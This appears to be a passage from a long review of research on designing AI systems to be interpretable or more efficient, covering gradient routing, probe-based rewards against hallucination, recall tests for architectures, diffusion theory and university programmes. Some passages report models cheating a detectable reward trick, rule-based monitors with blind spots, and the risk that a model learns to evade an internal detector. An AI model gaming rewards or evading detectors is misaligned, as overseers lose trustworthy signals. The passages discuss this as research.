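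It is less clear why GRAFT works. In the number task, the model was already earning full reward through the detectable trick, so training did little to push it towards others. That cannot explain the coding result, because the records were fixed in advance. Absorption might explain it, but Ward and colleagues call their evidence for absorption weak, and they did not find the clear separation of updates that Shilov and colleagues had reported. GRAFT can also fail if the model learns only to cheat, or if useful skills end up in the group that developers delete. The monitors in the reinforcement learning tests were simple rules with known blind spots, and a language model used as the monitor might behave differently.

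Routing lets a developer know where an ability is in the network but not how it works, since the reserved neurons can be as hard to interpret as any others.

### Choosing what an example teaches

Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, an essay from February 2026, proposes choosing what a model learns from each example. The method first predicts what the example would teach, then alters the update. To make the prediction, Goodfire uses a sparse autoencoder's features and calculates

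effect on feature i = average over tokens of aᵢ × (dᵢ · g)

where aᵢ is the feature's activation, dᵢ is its direction and g is the gradient in the running vector.

For example, training a model on many pieces of arithmetic written in pirate slang would improve its maths and also make it talk like a pirate. The calculation separates these two effects and identifies other, unintended ones, such as more encouraging language and more phrases beginning with "So". A developer could then ask, in ordinary words, for the maths without the slang. Eventually, a language model with a written set of principles might make such choices for every training example.

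Goodfire found that removing the part of the gradient that points towards pirate slang does not stop the model from learning it, because training still rewards the slang and the model learns to represent it another way. In an interview described in The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, Goodfire's Tom McGrath argues that successful methods must change what training rewards. Goodfire writes that some algorithms can remove the slang, but its essay does not describe them. Goodfire also writes that current techniques work mainly on fairly simple behaviours and small circuits.

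### Rewards from a model's own activations

The company's first detailed demonstration is narrower. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used probes to reduce hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) in Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT. Checking every claim with a web search is too slow and expensive for reinforcement learning, so the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model with web search, check a sample of Gemma's claims. They then trained probes on Gemma's activations to predict the verdicts.

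One probe finds factual claims in the text, and another estimates whether each is false. If the second probe flags a claim, Gemma has to maintain, retract or correct it. Two more probes grade the retractions and corrections. The reward is this grade multiplied by the original Gemma's scores for clarity and relevance. The grading probes run on a frozen copy of Gemma that processes the text written by the model being trained, so training cannot raise the grade by changing the activations the probes read.

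According to Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, the company's own summary, about 360 training steps cost $2,500. The same money would have paid for three to five steps with Gemini as the judge. On 999 new prompts, the full system reduced hallucinations by 58%, with no loss on standard benchmarks. It generated 32 candidate retractions or corrections for each flagged claim and used the one with the best grade. The reduction had three sources:

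| Source | Reduction |
|---|---|
| The trained model made fewer false claims to begin with | 10% |
| Corrections in the text prevented later errors | 35% |
| Corrections and retractions fixed the flagged claims | about 13% |

The 58% reduction therefore comes from the model and its detectors together, and only a small part of it comes from the model's own behavior. An untrained Gemma that used the same detectors and inserted its own corrections achieved a reduction of about 31%.

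A general objection to this kind of training is that a model may learn to evade an internal detector, which developers could then no longer trust. Goodfire replies that the frozen copy removes the easiest way to do this, and that the probes worked equally well on the trained model's own activations. It concludes that changing behaviour was easier for the model than changing its representations, but calls this a first data point. The company also suggests using faster tools, such as sparse autoencoders, during training and slower, more thorough ones to test the finished model. It concedes that this approach is still hypothetical, and that tools based on the same assumptions about how models store information could miss the same things.

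## Choosing architectures from small tests of mechanism

Researchers can also use what they know about mechanisms to choose an architecture, with the aim of making a model better or cheaper. They find out which internal operation a skill depends on, build a small task that needs this operation, and compare candidate layers on it before training a large model. The layer they choose may be just as opaque as the one it replaces, so this method does not produce models that are interpretable by design.

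### Recall and the induction head

The most widely used of these tasks is associative recall. A model reads pairs of keys and values, then one of the keys again, and has to supply its value:

A 4 B 7 A ?

The answer is 4. The pairs change from one sequence to the next, so the model can't memorise them in training.

Transformers usually solve this with an induction head, which relies on another attention head in an earlier layer. The earlier head records the previous token at each position, which is A at "4" and B at "7". At the final A, the induction head uses these records to find a token that came after an A. It finds "4" and copies it by raising its logit. The mechanism takes two layers because the records must be in place before the induction head can use them. *Direct access attention* (2026) cites a 2024 result that a single layer would have to be exponentially larger to do the same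 task.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) connected this mechanism with in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as it reads more of a text. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested the connection by ablation, setting all induction heads to zero. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters then predicted artificial sequences no better than chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect. A model with three billion parameters did much worse without its induction heads but stayed above chance, so it probably had another way to do part of the task.

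### Layers designed to pass the test

Attention compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the comparisons. It also has to store keys and values for the whole text. A state space model instead keeps a memory of fixed size, called the state, and updates it at each token:

new state = A × old state + B × input

The computation per token stays the same however long the text is, but the state has to hold everything the model might use later.

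Early models of this kind were worse than transformers at predicting text. To find out why, *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Stanford and Buffalo, used recall and a simpler induction task, in which the model repeats the token that followed a special marker earlier in the sequence.

| Two-layer model | Induction task | Associative recall |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0% | 25.0% |
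| S4D | 35.6% | 86.0% |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% |
| H3, the new design | 100% | 99.8% |
| Attention | 100% | 100% |

Fu and colleagues concluded that the two older designs, S4D and Gated State Spaces, could not reliably remember what followed an event or compare tokens at different positions. H3 has a part for each task. A small state holds the last few tokens, so when the layer reads "4", it can tell that A came just before. Multiplying that signal by the signal for "4" stores "4" in a second, long-lasting state. Another multiplication outputs "4" when A appears again.

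At 125 million parameters, H3 had a perplexity of 21.0 on web text, compared with 20.6 for a transformer and at least 24.0 for the older designs. A hybrid of H3 with two attention layers beat the transformer, with a perplexity of 19.6. But Gated State Spaces with two attention layers reached 19.8, so once a model had some attention, designing its other layers for recall made little difference.

In *Hyena Hierarchy*, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) made the recall tasks harder with longer sequences and larger vocabularies. Their Hyena layer alternates two operations that need little computation. A long convolution mixes earlier tokens using weights that depend on how far back each one is, and a gate multiplies the result by numbers computed from the current token. A Hyena model with 335 million parameters matched a transformer's perplexity on the Pile, a large text collection, using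 20% less computation.

### Where the first recall tests fell short

A Stanford and Buffalo group then looked at which words these models still got wrong. Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023), in *Zoology*, trained 17 language models and singled out tokens that a model could have recalled, meaning the second half of a pair that had already appeared in the text and was rare in the training data. If a text has introduced "Tim Rice", for example, the "Rice" after a later "Tim" is one of these. They made up 6.4% of all tokens but accounted for 82% of the average gap between attention and models built from convolutions and gates. At about 360 million parameters, the perplexities were:

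| Model | Recall tokens | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 1.98 | 10.62 |
| Hyena | 3.83 | 10.75 |
| H3 | 4.81 | 11.00 |

On the recall tokens, a transformer with 70 million parameters beat a Hyena model with 1.4 billion.

H3 and Hyena had done well on recall tasks with one query per sequence, always at the same position, and usually with fewer than 50 different tokens. Real text requires several recalls at varying distances, from a vocabulary of many thousands. Arora and colleagues proposed multi-query associative recall to test this. A model reads a sequence such as "A 4 B 3 C 6 F 1 E 2" and then has to give the number that followed each of A, C, F, E and B. Convolutions do badly at this because their weights depend on distance, so a match nine tokens back and one ten tokens back need different weights, whereas attention finds a match by its content. Hybrids that added a little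 attention, only where the input required it, closed up to 97.4% of the gap to attention.

The same group used the new task to design Based, a more efficient alternative to full attention. *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2024) proves that the memory a recurrent model needs for perfect recall grows at least in proportion to the length of the sequence. No update rule avoids this, so a designer has to decide how much memory to give the model. Based combines ordinary attention over a short window, such as the last 64 tokens, with linear attention, which adds all earlier keys and values into a matrix of fixed size. The table below compares models of about 1.3 billion parameters. Mamba, the strongest alternative to Based, is a state space model whose updates depend on the input.

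| | Transformer | Based | Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, all tokens | 7.26 | 7.43 | 7.48 |
| Perplexity, recall tokens | 1.74 | 1.87 | 1.96 |
| Extracting facts from documents (FDA) | 73.2% | 24.4% | 12.9% |
| Common-sense questions | 47.6% | 46.7% | 46.8% |
| Tokens generated per millisecond | 1.0 | 24.3 | 25.7 |

Based was nearly twice as accurate as Mamba at extracting facts, but still 49 percentage points behind the transformer. The small difference in overall perplexity barely reflects these gaps.

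### Six tasks and 500 language models

Recall is only one of the things a language model has to do. Poli, Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures*, a project involving Stanford and the company Together AI, assembled six tasks into a procedure they call mechanistic architecture design, or MAD:

| Task | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| In-context recall | Answer several queries about pairs in the sequence |
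| Fuzzy recall | Do the same when keys and values are one to three tokens long |
| Noisy recall | Do the same with irrelevant tokens mixed in |
| Selective copying | Repeat certain tokens in order and skip the rest |
| Compression | Pack a sequence into one vector from which a small network can rebuild it |
| Memorisation | Learn fixed pairs that never change between sequences |

Researchers build a tiny model from each candidate design, with four layers and a width of 128, and train it on each task at several levels of difficulty. Each model takes minutes to train. For recall, they lengthen the sequences from 128 to 1,024 tokens, enlarge the vocabulary from 16 to 128, or shrink the training set from 12,800 examples to 800, changing only one of these at a time. The score is the average accuracy over all levels. They try six combinations of training settings for each design and count only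 the best. Designs without attention must also have the same total state size, 4,096 numbers, because a larger state improves recall regardless of how the layer uses it.

Poli, Thomas and colleagues scored 21 designs. Mamba was best at compression and Hyena at fuzzy recall, which suggested combining different layers in one model. Hybrids that alternated attention with another kind of layer scored 8.1% higher on average than designs with only one kind of layer. Splitting the state into larger heads raised scores by 2.3%, and replacing the feed-forward layers with mixtures of experts raised them by 1.7%.

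Finally, the researchers checked these choices on real text by training more than 500 language models with between 70 million and seven billion parameters. At each compute budget, they tried several model sizes and compared each design at its best size. Hybrids of Hyena and attention did best when about a quarter of the layers were attention. The new designs had up to 20% lower perplexity than Mamba, Hyena and a transformer in the style of Llama 2, which were strong baselines in early 2024.

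Among successive versions of Hyena, higher scores on the small tasks went with lower perplexity at every compute budget, in a roughly linear relationship. This is encouraging but covers only a handful of closely related designs. The follow-up with Mamba compared only the original and a hybrid, and the correlation between families was noisier. The memorisation task had no predictive value because all the designs scored about the same on it.

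Tests on a four-layer model also cannot show how to arrange 24 layers. In a hybrid with 750 million parameters, strictly alternating Hyena and attention gave a worse perplexity (9.52) than eleven other arrangements (9.25 to 9.41). Rankings also changed with the data. When the models read single bytes instead of word fragments, the transformer did worse than every alternative tested, including those with no attention.

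### Checking how a layer recalls

Two types of layer can get similar scores on recall but compute the answer differently. In *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, also from Stanford but by a different Arora, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) tested for this difference by swapping internal states, as in tests of causal abstraction. They trained two-layer models on sequences of 32 key-value pairs. After training, they changed the key that the query referred to, so that the model no longer answered correctly, and then restored the original activation at one position between the two layers. If restoring it at the value's position recovers the correct answer, the model has stored the pair there, as an induction head requires. If restoring it at the final query recovers the answer, the first layer has already looked it up.

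| Design (width 256) | Probability of right answer | After changing the key | Restored at the value | Restored at the query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100% | 4.8% | 100% | 4.3% |
| Based | 98.5% | 7.4% | 98.5% | 7.1% |
| Mamba | 90.3% | 4.9% | 5.4% | 90.3% |
| DeltaNet | 84.8% | 1.3% | 0.5% | 84.7% |
| Hyena | 29.9% | 1.5% | 1.6% | 29.9% |

This task had 8,192 different keys and values instead of the original task's ten tokens. H3 had scored 99.8% on the original, but here the probability it gave the right answer was always below 2%.

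Mamba seemed to look up the answer in one step, so Arora, Rathi and colleagues examined the parts inside its layers. Before each state update, Mamba runs a short convolution over four neighbouring tokens. Mamba failed the task when they cut this to one token, but succeeded with two. In nine of ten working models, the convolution carried the key's information forward to the next key, so in "A 4 B 7" the association between A and 4 ended up at B. The researchers count this as induction in an unusual place, which they had missed at first because they tested only for induction between layers.

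They also built a harder task, Associative Treecall, in which related tokens don't have to be next to each other, as in "John had chicken and Mary had pork. The chicken was eaten by". Mamba did best on this task. Even without its short convolution, it learned a two-layer mechanism much like a transformer's. The mechanism a model learns therefore depends on the task as well as the architecture. All these models were small and were trained only on artificial data.

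### Borrowing structure from another network

Researchers can remove a short convolution and see what stops working. With other features of an architecture, such as connections that skip layers, they may know that the feature helps training without knowing why. In *Training the Untrainable* (Subramaniam, Mayo and colleagues, 2024), a group at MIT and Johns Hopkins describe guidance, a method for passing on an architecture's advantages without copying its layout. A "target" network that trains badly learns its task while also matching the internal representations of a "guide":

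total loss = task loss + Σ (1 − similarity of matched layers)

The similarity measure, centred kernel alignment, calculates how alike each network's activations are for every pair of inputs in a batch, then compares the two resulting tables. If the guide gives two cat photos similar activations and a truck very different ones, training rewards the target for the same pattern while the guide's weights stay fixed. The target can use any of its units to produce the pattern, so the two networks' layers can have different widths.

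The guide does not need training. An untrained guide has learned nothing about the task, so any benefit must come from its architecture. Fully connected networks normally memorise their training photos and fail on new ones, but they did not do so immediately when guided by an untrained image network. In other experiments, transformer guides helped recurrent networks copy sequences, and recurrent guides helped transformers decide whether a string contains an odd number of ones. Subramaniam and colleagues also got lasting benefits when they disconnected the guide early, which suggests that fully connected networks could train better from different starting weights.

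The networks were not trained to their limits, and the guided fully connected ones were still too inaccurate to be useful. So far, guidance is mainly a way to study what an architecture contributes. It doesn't make the target network easier to understand, because matching another network's representations doesn't explain either network.

### Predictions at larger scale

The most thorough check of small tests against large models comes from Zeyuan Allen-Zhu. Part 4.1 of *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) introduced a synthetic "playground", a set of artificial training tasks that isolate skills such as reasoning and the use of stored knowledge. It led to Canon layers, which add a weighted sum of the current token's vector and the three before it:

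new hₜ = hₜ + w₀hₜ + w₁hₜ₋₁ + w₂hₜ₋₂ + w₃hₜ₋₃

Each w holds one learned weight per coordinate. The layer gives an induction head direct access to the previous token, which would otherwise require another head.

Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) compares the playground's predictions with results from 64 language models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters. Here, linear models are those with a fixed-size memory, and gated linear attention is the simplest of them.

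| Prediction from models under 100 million parameters | 1.3 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | Up to 8 billion parameters, 1–2 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Canon layers improve transformers | No clear gain | Gain in every matched pair |
| With Canon layers, gated linear attention matches the more elaborate Gated DeltaNet | Differences within noise | Confirmed |
| Linear models are poor at retrieval | Partly visible | Confirmed |
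| Linear models learn multi-step retrieval more slowly | All models fail | No model succeeds reliably |

An eight-billion-parameter transformer with Canon layers needed about 30% fewer training tokens than a plain one to reach the same score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test. The modified transformer also used a different position encoding, so the gain can't be attributed to Canon layers alone. Allen-Zhu designed both the playground and the layers, so an independent replication would strengthen the evidence.

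In the retrieval test, a model read five people's birth years scattered through 2,000 tokens of unrelated text and had to give the first person's. The best linear model with eight billion parameters was right 68.2% of the time, while both transformers were right more than 97% of the time. This weakness did not show in the average of 13 standard benchmarks, where the best linear models were slightly ahead, or in a popular retrieval test that hides a "magic number" in the text. With 500 tokens of text, every model scored at least 99.4% on that test, probably because a sentence about a magic number stands out.

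Nobody has confirmed the playground's ranking of designs on multi-step retrieval in a large model. Allen-Zhu told the models, for instance, that Ann was born in 1987 and that Bob was born in the same year as Ann, then asked for Bob's birth year. There were three possible years, so guessing would score 33%. The largest transformers scored about 50%, and the other models scored close to 33%. Allen-Zhu sees this as a reason to rely on the playground, since a large run costs about $100,000 and still can't rank designs on this skill.

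### Hybrids in current models

Linear layers are weak at retrieval, which helps explain why large models that use them also keep some attention layers. Jamba and Qwen3-Next alternate the two, and Falcon-H1 runs them in parallel. Many later open models combine attention with Mamba2 or Gated DeltaNet layers.

Small tests probably influenced these models through the design of their layers. Arora, Rathi and colleagues list the papers that introduced Mamba and Mamba2 among those that used associative recall, and Gated DeltaNet's update rule was meant to improve recall. This does not show that MAD determined how much attention any of the models has. Designers usually explain hybrids as a compromise between quality and efficiency, which they could have reached without MAD. The connection to small tests is more direct at the research institute Ai2, whose *olmo hybrid* report includes synthetic evaluations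 and proofs about what hybrids can compute. Two very large open models, Inkling and Marin, have added short convolutions since Allen-Zhu published the Canon results, although other designs had used them for years. *Composer* automates the search for hybrids by testing designs at small scale and enlarging the best ones. Its models had lower loss than Llama 3.2 at sizes from 350 million to three billion parameters.

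## The research programmes at Stanford and MIT

Many of the designs described so far came from small groups at the two universities. Stanford researchers worked on concept bottlenecks, Backpack models, causal abstraction and recall tests for architectures. MIT researchers worked on self-explaining networks, Kolmogorov–Arnold networks and the concept layer in a self-driving car. Each university has also led a larger programme with a more general aim:

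| | Physics of Learning and Neural Computation | Understanding the World Through Code |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | Surya Ganguli, Stanford | Armando Solar-Lezama, MIT |
| Funder | Simons Foundation, a private philanthropy | National Science Foundation (NSF), a US government agency |
| Money | Up to $2 million a year for four years, with a possible three more | $10 million over five years |
| Start | 2025 | April 2020 |
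| Members | 17 principal investigators, none at MIT | MIT, Stanford and four other universities |

The NSF project, whose funding period ended in March 2025, seems to be the only programme in this field that the two universities have shared. Their other programmes are separate but have a common aim, and individual researchers at the two universities work together. For example, *Neuro-Symbolic Concepts* (Mao, Tenenbaum and Wu, 2025), by two researchers at MIT and one at Stanford, describes agents whose concepts are part program and part neural network.

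### Choosing data and network size in advance

The Simons Foundation describes its collaboration as "treating AI as a complex physical system". Physicists have long studied materials in which billions of interacting particles produce properties that no single particle has. Similarly, abilities such as reasoning emerge from billions of weights that change together during training. According to Stanford HAI's *Three Reasons Why Universities are Crucial for Understanding AI* (2025), the collaboration, which spans 12 universities, aims to find out how the training data, the architecture, and the learning dynamics (the way the weights change during training) combine to produce such abilities.

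Designers now work mostly by trial, training several models and keeping the best one. With a theory of how networks learn, they could calculate beforehand which data a task needs and how large the network has to be. Eva Silverstein, a Stanford physicist in the collaboration, points out that surplus connections are expensive. Developers can sometimes prune them after training, but only after paying to train them. To leave them out from the start, developers would have to know how the network will learn.

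The *Simons Collaboration on the Physics of Learning and Neural Computation Annual Meeting*, the Simons Foundation's programme for a September 2026 conference, gives the goal as better and more efficient AI through "rational design principles" and lists results so far. Matthieu Wyart of Johns Hopkins presents the first theory that predicts how quickly a language model's errors fall as its training text grows. Michael Douglas of Harvard presents simplified attention models that make it possible to calculate when a longer chain of reasoning helps, stops helping or does harm. Cengiz Pehlevan, also at Harvard, reports that companies have adopted some of the group's ideas about efficient training. These results appear in short abstracts without figures, whereas Ganguli's theory of image generators, which he began before the collaboration, comes with detailed measurements.

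### Why a perfectly trained image generator would only copy

A diffusion model makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at a time. To train one, a program adds noise to training images and adjusts the network to estimate the clean image from the noisy one. For a finite set of training images, the best possible estimate has a simple formula:

estimate = Σ (training image) × (probability that the noisy image came from it)

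Suppose there are only two training images of nine pixels each, one all black (every pixel −1) and one all white (every pixel +1). If the noise has variance σ² and the noisy pixels add up to s, the formula gives every pixel the same estimate, tanh(s/σ²). With s = 1.8 and σ² = 4, the estimate is 0.42, a pale grey, because there is a 71% chance that the noisy picture came from the white image. The model therefore moves all nine pixels towards white, which raises s and makes white even more likely. The falling noise has the same effect. Even if s stayed at 1.8, the estimate would rise to 0.95 once σ² fell to 1. The picture ends up all white, an exact copy of a training image.

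A diffusion model that learned its task perfectly from a finite training set could only reproduce its training images. Yet diffusion models do make new images. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, conclude that the novelty must come from the network's failure to learn the task perfectly, and they look for the cause of that failure in its architecture.

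Convolutional networks have two relevant constraints. One is locality: at each step, the network updates a pixel using only a patch of the image around it. The other is equivariance: the network applies the same weights everywhere, so it treats a pattern the same way wherever the pattern appears. Kamb and Ganguli worked out the best estimate a network can make under each constraint, and what pictures would result:

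| Constraint | Pictures the model can make |
|---|---|
| None | Copies of training images |
| Equivariance | Copies of training images, shifted sideways or up and down |
| Locality | Mosaics of training patches, each in its original position |
| Both | Mosaics of training patches from any position |

In a larger version of the black-and-white example, each pixel's colour depends only on the 3×3 patch around it. The sum of the patch determines which colour the pixel turns, so distant parts of the picture can turn different colours. In a finished picture, every pixel has the majority colour of its patch. A finished picture can't contain a single white pixel on a black background, because eight of the nine pixels in its patch are black. It can contain vertical stripes at least two pixels wide, because a pixel at the edge of a stripe still has six pixels of its own colour in its patch. The number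 of different pictures the model can make from two training images grows exponentially with the size of the picture.

### How closely the theory matches real networks

The theory needs one measurement from a trained network, the patch size at each stage of generation. Patches start large and shrink to less than about five pixels across. With those sizes fixed, Kamb and Ganguli can compute a picture from the training images without any further training.

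They gave the theory and the trained networks the same starting noise and compared the resulting pictures. The measure, r², is 1 for a perfect match. These are the medians for two convolutional designs, ResNet and U-Net:

| Training images | ResNet | U-Net |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Clothing | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR10) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Faces | 0.96 | 0.90 |

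The paper's abstract gives slightly higher figures, 0.94 to 0.96, for the best model on each dataset. The U-Net result for faces uses the version of the theory without equivariance. A U-Net's patches can cover the whole image, so its output can depend on where each pixel is, and eyes and mouths are always in roughly the same place in these photographs.

The theory also reproduces the networks' mistakes. Networks trained on pictures of clothing sometimes draw trousers with three legs, and the theory produces them too when given the same starting noise. Late in generation, whether part of the image becomes a leg depends only on a few pixels around it, regardless of how many legs there are elsewhere. To fix the error, a designer would need to let distant parts of the image influence each other at this stage.

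Attention provides such a link, and the theory is less accurate for networks that use it. Kamb and Ganguli compared the theory's predictions with 100 images from a U-Net with attention layers and got a median r² of 0.77, compared with 0.48 when they assumed that the network copies training images. In many cases the network seemed to start from the predicted mosaic and make a recognisable object out of it, a step the theory does not explain.

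### How many images are enough

A sequel, *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models* (Hunt, Kamb and Ganguli, 2026), calculates when a model of this kind stops copying its training images. Singling out one of N training images takes ln N units of information. The model copies if a noisy patch carries more than that about the image it came from, and makes new images if the patch carries less. If a patch carries 8 units, the threshold is e⁸, or about 3,000 images, so a model trained on 1,000 images would copy them and one trained on 10,000 would not.

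This is close to the kind of answer the Simons collaboration is looking for, because it can be used to calculate, before any training, how much data is needed. The requirement is also modest. For natural images, ln N has to grow in proportion to the picture's side length raised to a power that is typically between 0.1 and 0.3. With a power of 0.2, doubling the side would raise the requirement from 10,000 images to about 39,000. If the requirement grew exponentially with the number of pixels, the same doubling would raise it to 10,000 trillion.

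The calculation applies to an idealised model, and real networks resemble it only for part of their training. Hunt and colleagues found that diffusion transformers, which are not built from convolutions, and U-Nets with attention matched the theory best after 10 to 30 passes through the training data, with an r² of around 0.9, and that the match then slowly worsened. The theory leaves out other tendencies a network may have, such as a preference for linear functions.

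Researchers also disagree about where locality comes from. In *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* (2025), a paper led from MIT, Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues attribute it to the training images. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are usually similar, so nearby pixels are the most useful ones for removing noise. The best linear denoiser also relies on nearby pixels, even though it has no convolutions, and on specialised datasets the pattern is completely different. The finding that transformers behave locally early in training fits this explanation.

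But the data can't be the whole explanation either. In *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, Levine and Weiss (2026) trained several versions of a U-Net on the same 1,000 photographs of faces. They varied the number of pooling layers, which shrink the picture inside the network and so widen the patch each output pixel depends on. With four pooling layers the model mostly copied its training images, with three it made fairly realistic new faces, and with two the faces were badly distorted. Keeping three layers but reducing the number of channels made the faces blurry, even though the patch size was the same. Levine and Weiss conclude that a diffusion model succeeds only if the architecture's tendencies suit the data. If they are right, a designer has to choose the architecture and the data together, and patch size is only one of the choices.

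### Stanford's language researchers and their course

Ganguli derives a network's behaviour from a few assumptions, with little need to look inside it. Stanford's language researchers in the causal abstraction group instead look for variables inside trained language models and swap them to test a hypothesis. In spring 2026 the group taught a new course on interpretability with the company Goodfire. Thomas Icard of Stanford and Atticus Geiger, now at Goodfire, were among the four instructors.

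The course began with five weeks of lectures built around programming notebooks. Students learned to use probes, steer models, and design pairs of inputs that differ only in the variable under test. Researchers from universities and companies then gave four weeks of guest lectures, and the students finished with their own projects. Stanford received more than 200 applications and enlarged the class, but could not admit everyone because it was short of staff, project mentors and computing power.

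### Understanding the World Through Code

The NSF project aimed to make machine learning more useful to scientists. A network trained on laboratory data may predict well without suggesting a hypothesis or a new experiment. NSF funded the team to develop learning methods that produce "models in code", similar to those scientists write by hand. Digital Watch's *US universities launch projects to demystify AI black boxes* quotes a more ambitious version of the aim, "turning AI black boxes into human-interpretable computer code".

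Grantome, a database of research grants, lists MIT's share as $2.2 million and describes the approach as neurosymbolic. A neural network handles the parts of a problem that are hard to write as explicit rules, and a program handles the rest. In a hypothetical example from animal behaviour, a network could locate two mice in a video, and a learned program could classify one as following the other if they stay less than 5 centimetres apart while both are moving. A biologist could read that rule, question the 5-centimetre threshold and plan an experiment to test it, although the network that locates the mice would still be opaque.

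The project's members chose to work in four fields: organic chemistry, RNA splicing, cognitive and behavioural science, and computing systems. They also helped establish neurosymbolic programming as a separate research area. *CSAIL researchers team up for neurosymbolic programming summer school*, from MIT's computer science and AI laboratory (CSAIL), describes one of their efforts to teach it, a summer school where Solar-Lezama was among the speakers.

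A successor would have to win a new competition. NSF's *Expeditions in Computing (Expeditions)* (2026), the call for the next awards of this type, offers up to $15 million over seven years. Its suggested topics include theories of how systems learn "and can be interpreted". Preliminary proposals were due on 2 December 2026, and projects would start in about mid-2028.

### Turning a trained network into a Python program

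The most literal attempt to turn a network into code came from Max Tegmark's group at MIT, with other funding. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, present a method called MIPS. It works on recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and keep a hidden state:

new state = f(old state, input)

output = g(new state)

Both f and g are small neural networks. MIPS has four steps.

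First, it searches for the smallest network that gets every test example right. It tries larger and larger networks until one succeeds, then works back towards the smallest that still does.

Second, MIPS looks for a simpler set of weights that gives the same outputs. It transforms the hidden state so that the coordinates interact as little as possible, and rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number to that number.

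Third, it looks for discrete values in the hidden states. If a one-number state takes only the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, all the gaps are multiples of 1.5. Each value is 1.5 times a whole number, plus 0.2, so the network is storing the whole numbers 1, 2, 4 and 5. For tasks with bits, the states form clusters instead, and four clusters correspond to two bits.

Fourth, MIPS makes a table of what f and g do to these discrete values, searches for the shortest formulas that reproduce the table, and puts those formulas into a Python loop.

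A network trained to add binary numbers had four clusters of states. MIPS recovered two rules from it. The output digit is 1 if an odd number of the two input digits and the carry are 1, and the new carry is 1 if at least two of them are. Adding 3 (011) and 1 (001) from right to left works like this:

| Input digits | Old carry | Output digit | New carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
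| 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The result is binary 100, or 4. This is the method children learn for adding in columns, and the network learned it from examples alone. Michaud and colleagues then used a verification tool to prove that the program adds any two binary numbers correctly. No amount of testing could prove this for the network. They had to do this verification step by hand.

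MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, which was OpenAI's leading model when Michaud and colleagues ran the comparison in January 2024, solved 30 when given examples of inputs and outputs. MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not. The comparison is a poor guide to current language models, which are much better at programming. The researchers had also left out every task that their recurrent networks failed to learn. MIPS provides a readable version of something a network has already learned, and its failures are more informative about how well it does this than the comparison is. Some networks stored quantities as continuous values, for instance when finding the most common number in a list, so there were no discrete states to find. In others, the states were slightly too noisy, and a few wrong entries in the table made the search for a formula fail.

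Even Python code can be hard to read. When Michaud and colleagues skipped the simplification step for a network that adds up the last five numbers, they got a correct program with five interacting variables and constants such as 198 and 483. With the step included, the program stored the last five numbers and added them. The group had not yet tried the method on transformers.

### Explaining networks in words

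Other MIT groups describe networks in English. Jacob Andreas worked on MILAN, a system that writes a short description of every neuron in a network. A description based only on the images that activate a neuron most can be wrong. For example, if those images all show dogs on grass, the neuron may respond to dogs or to grass.

MAIA, an agent developed at CSAIL, uses a language model to run experiments that can tell these apart. It can edit a picture to put the dog on a beach, check whether the neuron is still active, and revise its description before running another test. MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models* presents such automated work as a way to check vision models for safety problems and bias. The automation saves people a lot of work, but the network being studied is an ordinary one, whose design doesn't ensure that every neuron has an accurate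 short description.

Andreas now hopes to "train models to talk about themselves in a way that is accurate" (Zewe, 2026, *Learning the language of machine learning*). Accuracy is difficult to achieve, and researchers would need to check the models' explanations by intervention. For instance, they could test an explanation that an applicant's name was ignored by changing the name and checking that the model's decision stays the same.

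*3 Questions*, an MIT News interview published in July 2026, describes a tool for people with no technical training. Many people now create their own chatbots by writing a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before any conversation. Pat Pataranutaporn, Anthony Baez and Sheer Karny of the MIT Media Lab built an interface called "neural transparency" that previews how such a chatbot is likely to behave.

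The researchers choose traits, such as empathy, honesty or sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). For each trait, they record the model's activations when a prompt asks for the trait and when it asks for the opposite, then subtract the second from the first to get a direction. For example, if the activations are (3, 1) for prompts that ask for flattery and (1, 2) for prompts that ask for bluntness, the direction is (2, −1). A user's own prompt with activations (2.5, 1) then has a flattery score of 2 × 2.5 − 1 × 1 = 4, compared with 5 for the prompts that ask for flattery and 0 for those that ask for bluntness. The interface shows the scores for all the traits in a circular chart before the user starts chatting.

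In the group's user study, people consistently overestimated the good traits of the chatbots they had designed and underestimated harmful ones such as sycophancy. This is a good reason to offer a preview, but it doesn't show that a particular preview is accurate. A score computed from the system prompt alone can't account for how a long conversation might change the chatbot's behaviour.

### The case for universities, and what holds them back

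Ganguli argues that universities have to do much of this research. In his view, companies focus on performance and can improve their models without fully understanding them, so the engineering is far ahead of the science. He also says "walls of secrecy are being erected" around the leading companies, while academics publish what they find. Stanford HAI adds that companies have little incentive and no obligation to share their results.

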